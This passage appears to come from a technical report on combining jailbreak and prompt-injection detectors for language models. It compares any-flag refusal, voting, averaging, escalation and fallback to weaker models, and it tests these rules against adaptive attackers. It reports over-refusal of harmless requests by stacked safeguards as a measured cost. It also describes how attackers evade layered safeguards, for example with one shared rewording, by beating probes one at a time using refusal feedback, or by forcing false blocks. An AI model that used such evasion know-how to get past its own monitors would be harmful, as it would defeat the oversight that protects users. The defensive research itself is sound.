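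Recalibrating MTK on real traffic brought its false-flag rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but average detection across 12 kinds of attack fell from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama 2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama 3. When false flags were limited to 1%, none of the detectors that use a model's internals averaged more than 42% detection. A detection rate measured with a threshold set on curated prompts may therefore be much higher than the rate an operator would get at the intended false-refusal rate.

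Small errors in the threshold can also greatly change how often a single kind of attack is caught. On Llama 2, MTK caught 11% of prompts from one attack, which appends a string to the request, at a threshold that flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts, and 100% at a threshold that flagged 7.6%.

The best calibration data are therefore harmless requests from the service itself, with the false-refusal rate measured separately for each major kind. If the operator doesn't know the future mix of requests, they can set the threshold so that every kind stays within the false-refusal budget, which keeps any mixture of those kinds within it too. The threshold for flagging will then be stricter, so the defence will miss more attacks.

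## Any-flag, voting, averaging and escalation compared on real detectors

Gosmar and Dahl (2026), in *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, ran three probes on 1,000 messages, stored every verdict, and then combined the verdicts in four ways. The messages imitate traffic between AI agents that plan a trip together. Half are attacks, such as attempts to override an agent's instructions or extract private data. The probes are:

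- a set of rules, made up of four text patterns that match well-known attack phrases
- a behavioural check, which looks for bursts of messages, repeated probing and abnormal message lengths
- a language model, either Gemma 4 12B or Qwen3 8B, which scores each message for five kinds of risk and flags it if any score reaches a fixed threshold

| Combination | Gemma 4: attacks caught, false flags | Qwen3: attacks caught, false flags |
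|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 419, 57 | 217, 11 |
| Any-flag | 419, 84 | 276, 58 |
| Majority of the three | 158, 23 | 99, 3 |
| Rules and model must both flag | 130, 23 | 99, 3 |
| Cascade | 419, 57 | 232, 23 |

In the cascade, two of the four text patterns can each flag a message on their own, and the model classifies the remaining messages. Gosmar and Dahl chose those two patterns for their precision before counting any results. The cascade is still an any-flag rule, but it leaves out the less reliable patterns.

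With Gemma, no combination did better than the model alone. Any-flag added 27 false flags without catching any more attacks, while majority voting missed 261 of the 419 attacks that Gemma caught.

### Why weak probes hurt both rules

The published totals are enough to work out how often each pattern of flags occurred:

| Probes that flagged | Gemma 4: attacks, harmless messages | Qwen3: attacks, harmless messages |
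|---|---|---|
| Model and rules | 130, 23 | 99, 3 |
| Model and behavioural check | 28, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Model only | 261, 34 | 118, 8 |
| Rules only | 0, 27 | 31, 47 |
| Behavioural check only | 0, 0 | 28, 0 |
| None | 81, 416 | 224, 442 |

A majority vote needs the rules or the behavioural check to agree with the model. Those two probes flagged only 158 attacks between them, so the vote couldn't have caught more than that even with a perfect model. There is also no sign that a rule match made Gemma's verdict more credible. A flag from Gemma alone was 7.7 times as common among attacks as among harmless messages, compared with 5.7 times for a flag from both Gemma and the rules, though the difference between those ratios could be chance.

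Gemma flagged every attack that the rules or the behavioural check flagged, so under any-flag those two detectors could only add false flags. Any-flag blocked 27 messages that only the rules had flagged, and none of them was an attack, whereas 16% of the messages with no flags were.

Qwen missed more attacks, which left more for the other probes to catch. Any-flag raised the share of attacks caught from 43.4% to 55.2%. The behavioural check caught 28 more attacks and added no false flags, while the rules caught another 31 but added 47 false flags. Any-flag over just Qwen and the behavioural check would have caught 245 attacks with 11 false flags.

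Recalibrating Qwen helped more than adding probes. Gosmar and Dahl split the messages into two halves, used one half to choose a common scaling for Qwen's thresholds, and tested the result on the other. Lowering every threshold by 40% raised the share of attacks caught on the test half from 39.7% to 68.9%, while the false-flag rate rose from 1.6% to 4.1%. Any-flag caught 55.2% of attacks on the full set, with a false-flag rate of 11.6%. At its original thresholds, Qwen caught a smaller share of attacks on the test half than on the full set, so the test half wasn't unusually easy. A team with one good probe should therefore tune its threshold before adding weaker ones.

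These results are less informative about probes of similar quality. The test also made the rules look worse than they might on real traffic, because the harmless messages deliberately included phrases that the rules match, such as quotations of attacks, while the attacks classed as medium or hard mostly avoided those phrases. Another language model, Grok 4.7, wrote all the messages, which may have made them easier for a language model to classify. A fifth of the "attacks" were hallucinations, such as false statements or prompts meant to produce them, rather than attempts to get round a safeguard.

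In the main test, the behavioural check flagged no harmless messages, mostly because nearly every conversation contained a single message and gave it little to analyse. On a separate set of 100 longer conversations, it flagged 40 of the 50 hostile ones and the rules flagged 23. Any-flag caught all 50, while requiring both flags would have caught only 13. But the behavioural check also flagged 25 of the 50 harmless conversations, including every one in which someone had a legitimate reason to repeat a question.

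### Unanimity among judges that flag too much

Requiring agreement can work well when every judge catches nearly all harmful responses. Yang (2026), in *The Cost of Thinking*, had three language models judge 1,440 responses that people had already labelled as harmful or safe. Each model recognised nearly all the harmful responses, but they also called some safe ones harmful. Roughly a fifth of the Qwen judge's "harmful" verdicts were wrong.

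Yang compared a two-of-three vote with a rule that all three judge models must agree. The unanimous rule had higher precision, with close to 100% of its "harmful" verdicts correct. It also can't have missed many harmful responses, because each judge missed so few.

Yang used the votes to label data for measuring how often jailbreaks succeed, not to block anything. A wrong "harmful" verdict inflated the measured success rate, so Yang had good reason to favour precision. Misses matter more in a jailbreak defence. Attackers may also write requests that mislead one of the judges, which is enough to prevent a flag under a unanimous rule.

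### Averaging the scores of two probes

*Beyond the Prompt* (Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues, 2026) compared any-flag refusal with score averaging on the same pair of activation probes in diffusion language models. These models start with a blank response and fill in its positions over several passes instead of writing from left to right, so they have activations for the response before they produce a word. One probe reads the activations for the prompt and the other reads those for the blank response.

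The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against the model LLaDA-8B, and the share of XSTest's safe but alarming-sounding questions that the model refused. ReNeLLM and PAIR are the attacks described earlier, and DIJA is an attack designed for diffusion models.

| Defence | Nine attacks, average | DIJA | PAIR | ReNeLLM | Safe XSTest questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 97.1% | 100% | 100% | 12.2% |
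| Prompt probe | 11.3% | 63.4% | 1.7% | 23.3% | 12.2% |
| Response probe | 11.6% | 6.3% | 30.0% | 39.4% | 20.0% |
| Any-flag | 3.7% | 6.3% | 1.7% | 18.9% | 20.0% |
| Weighted average | 3.3% | 8.6% | 0.6% | 14.4% | 15.6% |

These probes complement each other much better than Gosmar and Dahl's did. The prompt probe missed most DIJA attacks and the response probe missed many PAIR attacks, so either way of combining them cut the average success rate by about two thirds. Requiring both probes to flag an attack would have let at least 63% of DIJA attacks succeed.

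Averaging was only slightly better than any-flag at stopping attacks, with 3.3% succeeding compared with 3.7%. Each attack appears to have been tested on about 180 prompts, based on the percentages, so the difference is about seven successful attacks in 1,600. The difference was larger on XSTest, where averaging refused 15.6% of safe questions and any-flag refused 20.0%. Both refused less than 1% of ordinary science, mathematics and programming tasks, with averaging refusing slightly more.

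The results for individual attacks partly fit the earlier calculations, in which averaging dilutes a signal that only one probe picks up. On LLaDA-8B, averaging let through slightly more DIJA attacks than any-flag did, but fewer ReNeLLM attacks, which both probes partly detect. On Dream-7B, however, averaging also did better against DIJA, with 22.9% of attacks succeeding compared with 37.1% under any-flag.

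Hazimeh and colleagues used validation data to choose the best weight and threshold for the average, whereas their any-flag rule combined the two probes' own verdicts. Some of the average's advantage may therefore come from this tuning.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic researchers' defences against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers set each system to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, then ran it on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to jailbreak a model.

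Pairs of probes were combined by taking a weighted average of their raw scores, or logits. The best pair was an activation probe on the answering model and a guard model built from Claude Haiku 4.5. This pair let through far fewer attacks than either probe alone. Pairing the same guard model with a smaller one helped only a little, although it cost more to run than the best pair.

Cunningham and colleagues attribute this to differences in correlation. On the jailbreak attempts, the activation probe's scores correlated less with the guard model's scores than the two guard models' scores did with each other, even though all of them had learned from the same kind of training data. This suggests that using a different source of evidence can reduce correlation more than using a different guard model.

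The static comparison used the weights for each pair that minimised successful attacks on the test exchanges themselves, so every pair looks somewhat better than it would on new attacks. The effect is probably small for the best pair, since equal weights did almost as well. A more practical concern is that the activation probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the guard models did, even though all of them had the same refusal rate on WildChat.

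### Escalating a flag instead of refusing

Escalation means sending a flagged request to a further check instead of refusing it at once. In the production system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, it works as follows:

1. The activation probe scores every exchange while the model is writing its response.
2. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the guard model scores the exchange too.
3. The system computes 0.55 × the probe's logit + 0.45 × the guard model's logit, and stops the response if the result passes a second threshold.

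A shadow deployment tested the escalation system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5% of requests to the guard model, and the system refused 0.05%. An any-flag rule at the same threshold would have refused every request the probe flagged, or about 110 times as many.

Escalation keeps refusals low because the system refuses a request only if it passes two thresholds. The unanimous rule is similar, and both work best when each probe flags readily. Escalation also has the same weakness, since an attack that keeps the probe's score below the first threshold never reaches the guard model. A more accurate guard model can't catch those attacks.

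In the Gaussian model used earlier, if an attack raises the probe's score by 2 standard deviations and the probe may escalate 5.5% of harmless requests, 34% of attacks never reach the second check. Escalating 99% of attacks under the same limit would require a rise of about 3.9. A team can also escalate more traffic, but this uses more compute because the second check runs more often.

This system was the last of four that Anthropic tested. The first used one classifier for the request and another for the response, and stopped the exchange if either flagged it. Attackers got past this any-flag arrangement by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces and having the model disguise its answer, so that neither the request nor the response looked harmful on its own. The second system replaced both classifiers with a single one that reads the response together with the request. The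 third added a classifier that needs less compute in front of it, and the production system replaced that added classifier with the activation probe.

Red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, then tried to jailbreak each version. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

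| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and response classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers with escalation | 28 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Activation probe with escalation | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

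The saving in computation is large and clear. An activation probe adds almost no computation because it reuses numbers that the answering model has already computed, and the guard model runs on only a small share of traffic.

The improvement in security is less certain. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that got detailed answers to all eight questions. But if the production system had been exactly as vulnerable as the first one, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed the tests for the last two systems, replacing half the questions and showing the red-teamers sample questions with their grading criteria. Experts outside the bounty programme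 found universal jailbreaks for the third system, with considerable effort and automated tools.

The table still gives a reason to combine evidence before judging it. The single exchange classifier refused about half as much traffic as the two separate classifiers, and the red-team results show no sign that it was weaker. When harm is apparent only if a request and its response are read together, no rule for combining separate verdicts on them can recover what both classifiers missed.

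*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a different form of escalation, in which a language model judges only the cases that an activation probe is uncertain about. The probe decides the clear cases itself, both attacks and harmless requests. This combination missed fewer attacks than the language model did alone, and it used the language model on less than 10% of cases. The probe presumably caught some attacks that the language model would have let through. The work informed Google DeepMind's production defence against the use of its models for cyberattacks.

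OpenAI has deployed a similar arrangement, described in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Activation classifiers monitor the model as it generates a response. If they detect signs of harmful content, the system pauses the response while a separate check determines whether to block it. For biological risks, OpenAI also trains the model's own refusals separately from its classifiers to make their failures less correlated.

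According to the system card, the cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. As with HeteroGuard's panels, the increase could come from better detection or a stricter threshold. OpenAI describes the approach as more conservative and warns that it can cause friction for harmless users, so a stricter threshold probably explains at least part of it.

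### Sending flagged requests to a weaker model

A false flag does less damage if the user still gets a useful answer. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer requests that its classifiers flagged. The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy Fable's abilities by training on its outputs. Anthropic had deliberately set them to flag some harmless requests, and said an answer from Opus was a far better experience than a refusal. Requests were switched to Opus in fewer than 5% of sessions.

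Under the earlier cost formula, refusing a pattern of flags is worthwhile if its likelihood ratio is above *r*/*m*, where *r* is the number of harmless requests per attack and *m* is the cost of a miss in false refusals. Switching models changes both sides of the calculation. Suppose a switch costs a harmless user a share *h* of what a refusal would, and prevents a share *g* of the harm from an attack. If a pattern occurs in a share *a* of attacks and a share *b* of harmless requests, then:

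1. For every attack, switching prevents harm worth *a* × *g* × *m* on average.
2. It costs harmless users *r* × *b* × *h*.
3. Switching is therefore better than answering normally if *a*/*b* is above (*r*/*m*) × (*h*/*g*).
4. By the same reasoning, refusing is better than switching if *a*/*b* is above (*r*/*m*) × (1 − *h*)/(1 − *g*).

The third step shows that a milder response justifies acting on weaker evidence when *h* is smaller than *g*. The switch then spares harmless users most of the burden of a refusal while still preventing a larger share of the harm. If the weaker model is nearly as useful to attackers as the stronger one, *g* is close to zero and switching achieves little.

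For example, with the three equal probes from earlier and one request in 1,000 harmful, a single flag justifies refusal only if a miss is at least about 1,400 times as bad as a false refusal. If *h* is 0.1 and *g* is 0.8, a single flag justifies switching models once a miss is about 175 times as bad as a false refusal.

The table compares four policies on 100,000 requests, 100 of which are attacks. Losses are in units of one false refusal, and a missed attack counts as 1,000.

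| Policy | Harm from attacks | Cost to harmless users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse if a majority flag | 10,400 | 724 | 11,124 |
| Refuse on any flag | 800 | 14,248 | 15,048 |
| Switch models on any flag | 20,640 | 1,425 | 22,065 |
| Switch on one flag, refuse on two or more | 2,720 | 2,077 | 4,797 |

The last policy, which switches models on any flag and refuses on a majority vote, has less than half the loss of either kind of refusal alone. Switching models on every flag is the worst of the four, because the weaker model then helps with even obvious attacks. That result depends on *g*. If the weaker model's own safeguards refused most of those attacks, *g* would be much closer to 1 and the loss would fall.

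Evidence on Fable 5 suggests how to think about *g*. Anthropic's system card reports that, with its classifiers on, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks. Switching to Opus therefore removes the extra danger of the stronger model but leaves whatever help Opus would give. If Opus can do a task equally well, switching prevents no harm unless Opus refuses.

In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, demonstrate how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Opus 4.8 and several other less capable models could do the same. Anthropic nevertheless trained a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and accepted that it would flag routine coding and debugging more often.

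The same announcement describes a "safety margin" of requests that the classifiers block even though they are probably harmless. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. This is consistent with the formula, under which the margin should grow when misses become more harmful and false flags become less harmful.

Even false flags with minor consequences become a problem when there are many of them. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions switched to the weaker model, because the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a retrained classifier later cut these switches by about 85%. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research, so the reduction seems to have come largely from distinguishing requests better and from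 deciding to allow more of them.

Switching models also has drawbacks that refusing doesn't, because users may not notice that they got a worse answer. Fortune (2026) reported complaints from AI researchers that Fable 5 sent some requests about AI development to a less capable model. Anthropic responded by making those switches visible. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes independent evaluators who couldn't fully test Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus. If users can't tell which model answered, they can't report false flags, and *h* is larger than it looks.

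As of the release of Fable 5.2, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists Opus 5 as the fallback for biology and AI development, and Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity. The system outright blocks attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning, rather than switching models. Users can turn off automatic switching. A flag then pauses the conversation, and they choose whether to rewrite the message or send it to another model.

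OpenAI varies its response by user as well as by subject. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a stricter boundary that refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts OpenAI considers higher risk. This fits the cost formula, because attacks are more common among such accounts. A separate monitor checks for unauthorised actions by the model. If it pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be able to review the action and continue. In the API, which developers use to build the model into their own software, the task stops, so a false flag does more harm there.

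## Testing an any-flag stack against an adapting attacker

A miss rate measured on a fixed set of attacks describes attackers who never react to the defence. Real attackers see a refusal and try something else. This can raise the miss rate but usually not the rate of false refusals, because attackers choose which harmful requests to send but not what harmless users ask.

### What a false-refusal limit still guarantees

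As long as harmless traffic stays the same, a limit on false refusals holds whatever attackers send, but a detection rate holds only for one mix of attacks. The Neyman-Pearson lemma gives the best rule for a known mix, but that rule may do badly once attackers switch to a different mix.

Tondi, Merhav and Barni (2018), in *Detection Games Under Fully Active Adversaries*, analyse detection against an adapting attacker as a game. The defender picks a rule that keeps false alarms below a limit, and the attacker alters harmful inputs to avoid detection, up to a maximum amount of change. The false-alarm rate depends only on the defender's rule. For long sequences of data, the best rule flags inputs whose statistics are too far from those of harmless ones, so it needs no model of the attack. This rule is less useful against jailbreaks, because a well-disguised request can look statistically ordinary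 and many harmless requests are unusual.

The guarantee fails if the attacker can also alter harmless inputs. The defender must then allow for the worst such alteration, which makes attacks harder to detect. Tondi and colleagues show that, for common measures of change, this hurts detection as much as letting the attacker alter only harmful inputs, but by the sum of the amounts permitted for each kind of input.

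An attacker can make guard models block harmless requests. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, found innocent-looking strings of about 30 characters that made Llama Guard 3 block over 97% of them. The attacker must insert the string into other people's requests, for example by tampering with a prompt template they use. Under any-flag refusal, fooling one guard is enough to lock those users out, whereas a majority vote of three would require fooling two. Any-flag refusal therefore makes this attack easier, even though it makes jailbreaking harder.

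Attackers may also prefer some attacks because they take less effort. *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games* (Yasodharan and Loiseau, 2019) models an attacker who weighs the effort of each attack against its chance of success. The defender still uses a likelihood-ratio test, and as the number of observations grows, errors fall as fast as if the defender had to detect only the attack that takes the least effort. A jailbreak defence can't rely on this result because it usually has to judge a single request, but an easily copied jailbreak still deserves more weight in a test than one that takes an expert a week.

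### Getting past every probe at once

With three probes, the attacker has to get past all three under any-flag refusal but only two under majority voting.

The three equal probes from earlier each miss 20% of attacks. If their misses are independent, a new version of a request gets past any-flag refusal 0.8% of the time and a majority vote 10.4% of the time. An attacker who keeps writing new versions would need 125 on average to get past any-flag refusal and about 10 to get past a majority vote.

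Any-flag refusal loses its advantage over majority voting if the same change to a prompt gets past every probe. If the three probes always fail together, one version of the prompt in five succeeds, so the attacker needs five tries on average under either rule.

Feedback can also remove most of the added difficulty of evading several probes. If the refusal reveals which probe flagged the request, and the attacker can fix one problem without bringing back another, they can beat the probes one at a time. With three probes and five versions per probe, that takes about 15 attempts instead of 125. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* cites an attack by McKenzie and colleagues that defeated a pipeline of safeguards stage by stage in this way. A system should therefore give the same refusal whichever probe flagged the request.

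Low correlation between checks in an ordinary test doesn't protect a stack against an attacker who looks for inputs that all of them miss. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* tested checks on 560 actions by AI agents that should have been blocked, such as deleting a production database. A set of text-matching rules missed 13.4% and a language-model judge missed 10.5%, but only 1.3% got past both, about the rate expected if their misses were independent. With two language-model judges that each missed 10.5%, 5.2% got past both. Pairing a judge with the rules clearly worked better than pairing it with another judge, but nobody in this test was trying to evade the rules. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. If the rewording doesn't affect the judge, the pair's miss rate rises from 1.3% to the judge's own 10.5%. Even without an attacker, the rules missed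 52.9% of harmful actions in a set about cloud computing and other subjects that they weren't written for.

### A hundred attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *t* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵗ. For the three equal probes from earlier, this gives:

| Rule | One attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
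| Any-flag | 0.8% | 7.7% | 55% |
| Majority | 10.4% | 67% | over 99.9% |

The miss rate per attempt would have to be about 0.1% or lower to keep the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts below 10%.

In practice, attempts are not independent, partly because some harmful goals are harder to achieve than others. Suppose attempts succeed 8% of the time for one goal in ten and never for the rest. The average success rate is 0.8%, but after 100 attempts at each goal the attacker has achieved about 10% of the goals, not the 55% expected if every attempt had an independent 0.8% chance of success.

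Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in data from repeated attacks with 159 harmful prompts. The formula fitted each prompt well, but for most models the average success rate rose much more slowly, because some prompts almost never worked. The average rose faster for Llama 3 8B, the exception, because every prompt eventually worked on it.

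Success also depends on the wording of each attempt. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) separated the effect of changing a prompt from that of sampling another response to the same version. Across five open models, some prompts were much more sensitive to small changes than others. Earlier studies had fitted a power law to the average success rate, but Biroli found that the exponent drifts as attempts accumulate, so extrapolating from a short test can mislead. A statistical model that included both effects predicted the results of 10,000 attempts from tests with up to 100 variants. Most variants were made by adding random noise to the language model's numerical representation of the prompt, which users of a hosted chatbot can't do, though changing characters gave a similar pattern.

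Attackers can also learn from failures, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. This matters most when a blind spot covers a disguise rather than a subject. In the earlier example, the three probes shared a blind spot covering 10% of attacks, and any-flag refusal missed 85.7% of attacks inside it and 0.16% of the rest. If the blind spot covers certain subjects, an attacker who makes 100 attempts at each goal will achieve nearly all the goals in those subjects and about 15% of the others, or 23% overall. If it covers a disguise that works for any subject, an attacker who finds the disguise will succeed in 86% of later attempts. The average miss rate is 8.7% in both cases.

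Any-flag refusal usually takes more attempts to beat than majority voting, and failed attempts leave a record, so the operator has more chances to notice the attack. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) notes that providers may apply stricter filters to accounts that repeatedly break their policies. An attacker can respond by spreading the attempts over several accounts.

### Attacks that do not adapt

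Luo and Han ran one of the broadest tests of combined defences, covering 19 attacks and 15 defences. They combined guard models using any-flag refusal and gave each type of attack a fixed number of queries. When the guards checked responses, Llama Guard alone reduced attack success by 67% on average, WildGuard alone by 71%, and the two together by 84%. If the two had failed independently, the reduction would have been about 90%. Adding a third guard raised the reduction to 87%, and a fourth raised it to 88%.

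The recommended combinations were then tested on two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A combination of five guards and a modified prompt reduced attack success by 96% to 100%, but refused about 8% of the safe but alarming-sounding questions in XSTest. A pair of guards reduced attack success by 85% to 90% and refused 1.2% of those questions. Without the added defences, neither model refused any of them.

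These are good results, but Luo and Han chose the attacks for their success against undefended models, and they warn that attacks aimed at particular defences may be missing. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tailored existing attack methods to each of 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Against most of the defences, more than 90% of the tailored attacks succeeded. Two defences that let through as little as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks let through over 95% of adapted ones.

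Nasr and colleagues gave their attacks a large computing budget because they wanted to know whether they could beat each defence, not how much effort it would take. Their results are a strong reason to distrust fixed attack sets. But they tested the defences separately, so the results don't show how much harder it is to beat several at once.

### Seven safeguards under attack

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (August 2026), Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open model with weak safety training, and let any one of them stop an attack. They repeated the experiment on Llama 2 7B, which refuses much more readily. The attacks tried to elicit 100 harmful behaviours from a public benchmark, and three runs with different random seeds gave 300 attempts per result.

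The main attack was an automated search for ways of framing a request, which adapted to get past the safeguards it faced. Searches against a defended model started from the prompts produced by the search against the undefended model, so they had more time in total. The extra time explains how a safeguard can appear to make attacks slightly more successful.

The table shows how each safeguard did alone on Vicuna. The benchmark pairs its harmful prompts with harmless ones on similar subjects, and the last column shows how many of the harmless prompts got no answer.

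| Safeguard | What it does | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | Flags text that the model finds improbable | 72% | 8% |
| Token-anomaly check | Flags odd-looking text without using a model | 74% | 8% |
| Early activation probe | Reads an early layer of Vicuna | 75% | 15% |
| Middle activation probe | Reads a middle layer of Vicuna | 73% | 26% |
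| Guard model | Classifies requests and responses | 3% | 26% |
| Refusal prompt | Adds instructions that encourage refusal | 75% | 39% |
| Perturbation vote | Takes a majority over four randomly altered copies | 65% | 20% |

Only the guard model stopped most of the attacks, though some of the others had looked effective against attacks that didn't adapt. The middle activation probe flagged 89% of harmful requests in their plain form but none of the versions the search produced. The likelihood filter flagged every prompt that ended in a fixed string of gibberish but none of the fluent ones.

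### Same behaviour, same input or whole stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three ways to ask whether safeguards fail together:

- **Same behaviour:** when an attacker targets each safeguard separately, do the same harmful behaviours get past both? The prompts may be different.
- **Same input:** when both safeguards see the same prompt, do both miss it? The two-probe identity from earlier applies to this case.
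- **Assembled stack:** how often does an attack on the complete system succeed?

Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. For example, two safeguards might each let through versions of a malware request that the other would catch. They would fail on the same behaviour but on different inputs, and an attacker might still find another version that gets past both.

For pairs that didn't include the guard model, the same-behaviour phi ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. The phi of 0.620 between repeated attacks on the undefended model could explain values this high, so they aren't strong evidence of shared weaknesses. The highest pair exceeded 0.620 by only 0.026, while the three estimates behind that figure differed by up to 0.094.

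Most of the correlation came from some behaviours being easier to elicit than others. The safeguards still can't be treated as independent in a stack, because a behaviour that is easy to elicit tends to get past all of them.

For the same-input test, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same 800 prompts through every safeguard, 100 from each of eight searches. Neither the likelihood filter nor the early activation probe flagged any prompt, so both had the same results as undefended Vicuna and a phi of 1.000 with each other. Without the undefended model for comparison, these two inactive safeguards could be mistaken for active ones that make identical mistakes.

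Majority voting would have blocked at most seven of the 800 prompts, compared with at least 786 under any-flag refusal. Five of the safeguards give yes-or-no verdicts, so a majority needs three flags. Two of the five never flagged a prompt, so the other three would all have had to agree. Of those three, the guard model flagged 786 prompts, the middle probe 30 and the token-anomaly check seven. Other thresholds would change these figures.

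### The complete stack

The simplest way to predict the complete stack's miss rate is to count the behaviours that got past every member when the search attacked each one alone. The table compares this prediction with the results of attacking each stack as a whole.

| Stack | Predicted from its parts | Best member alone | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Six, without the guard model | 47% | 65% | 57% |
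| Likelihood filter and token-anomaly check | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both activation probes | 67% | 73% | 75% |
| Middle probe and refusal prompt | 67% | 73% | 76% |
| Token-anomaly check and perturbation vote | 59% | 65% | 66% |

Multiplying the six miss rates, which assumes the safeguards are independent, predicts a 14% miss rate for the stack without the guard model. Counting the shared behaviours gave a much closer estimate, but it was still too optimistic. The six safeguards together did better than the best of them alone, but no pair did. With the guard model included, the full stack's small advantage could easily be due to chance.

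Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and measurement to interactions between members, but luck in the attack could explain much of it. Two runs against undefended Vicuna each succeeded on 74% of behaviours, and with a phi of 0.620 between them, both would succeed on about 67%. Two safeguards that did nothing would therefore appear to cut the success rate from 74% to 67%, close to the gap for most of the pairs. A rough calculation from the study's model of difficulty suggests that six such runs would all succeed on only about half of the behaviours. A fairer prediction would count a behaviour as vulnerable for a member if any of several runs against that member succeeded, with the same number of runs against the complete stack.

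Interactions had a clearer effect on false refusals. OR-Bench is a separate set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse.

| Vicuna with | Matched harmless prompts refused | OR-Bench prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 8% | 16% |
| Guard model only | 26% | 35% |
| All seven, union of their separate refusals | 60% | 90% |
| All seven, if their refusals were independent | 81% | 97% |
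| All seven, measured | 83% | 99.5% |

When every probe receives the same text and only gives a verdict, an any-flag system refuses exactly the union of what its probes flag. This stack refused a further 23 of the 100 matched prompts that no member had refused alone. The refusal prompt and the perturbation vote also change what the model reads, and therefore what it writes. Vicuna might answer a slightly garbled request normally but refuse it when the instructions also tell it to be cautious.

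The 81% estimate is too high for independent safeguards. Each member's rate includes the 8% of prompts that Vicuna refuses anyway, so the calculation counts those refusals seven times. Counting them once gives about 68%, so the measured rate is well above what independence would predict.

*DefenseComposer* (2026), which tests combinations of defences against indirect prompt injection, offers a way to find such interactions. Three of the researchers examined 38 harmless tasks that failed under one four-part stack. They compared the full stack's records with those of each defence alone and of smaller stacks, which let them separate failures that one defence caused from failures that appeared only in combination.

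On these figures, the guard model alone was a much better choice for Vicuna than the full stack. Adding the other six safeguards reduced successful attacks from 3.0% to 2.3% but raised refusals of matched harmless prompts from 26% to 83%. Even if attacks were as common as these harmless prompts, the full stack would wrongly refuse more than 80 extra prompts for each extra attack it stopped. Ordinary requests would probably trigger fewer refusals, since the matched prompts were designed to resemble harmful ones.

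### A different attack and a different model

The guard model's 3% depended heavily on the attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tried an attack in which a language model reads the target's reply and rewrites its own prompt. This attack tested only about one thirtieth as many candidates as the main search. The guard barely reduced its success rate, from 22% against undefended Vicuna to 19%. The main search had combined ready-made framings that the guard recognised, whereas the second attack rewrote the request until it looked harmless. The 2% for the full stack comes from the main search alone and could be much too low for other attacks.

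On Llama 2, the main search succeeded on 15% of attempts without safeguards and on none of 300 with all seven. By the rule for zero failures given earlier, this is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1% for that attack, and possibly higher because the 300 attempts covered only 100 behaviours. But the stack also refused all 100 matched harmless prompts and all 400 prompts from OR-Bench, so its results were the same as those of a system that refuses everything. Without the safeguards, Llama 2 refused 50% of the matched prompts and 88% of the OR-Bench prompts.

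Without the guard model, 6.3% of attacks on Llama 2 succeeded, compared with 1.3% predicted from the members' individual results and 5.3% for the best member alone. The perturbation vote may have made this model less safe. Like SmoothLLM, it relies on random changes to copies of the prompt to break an attack. If the changes instead weaken the model's tendency to refuse, most copies get an answer, and the majority rule returns one of those answers. On 100 identical prompts, 23 attacks succeeded only with the vote and 12 only without it. This suggests that the vote made the model less safe, but the difference could be due to chance.

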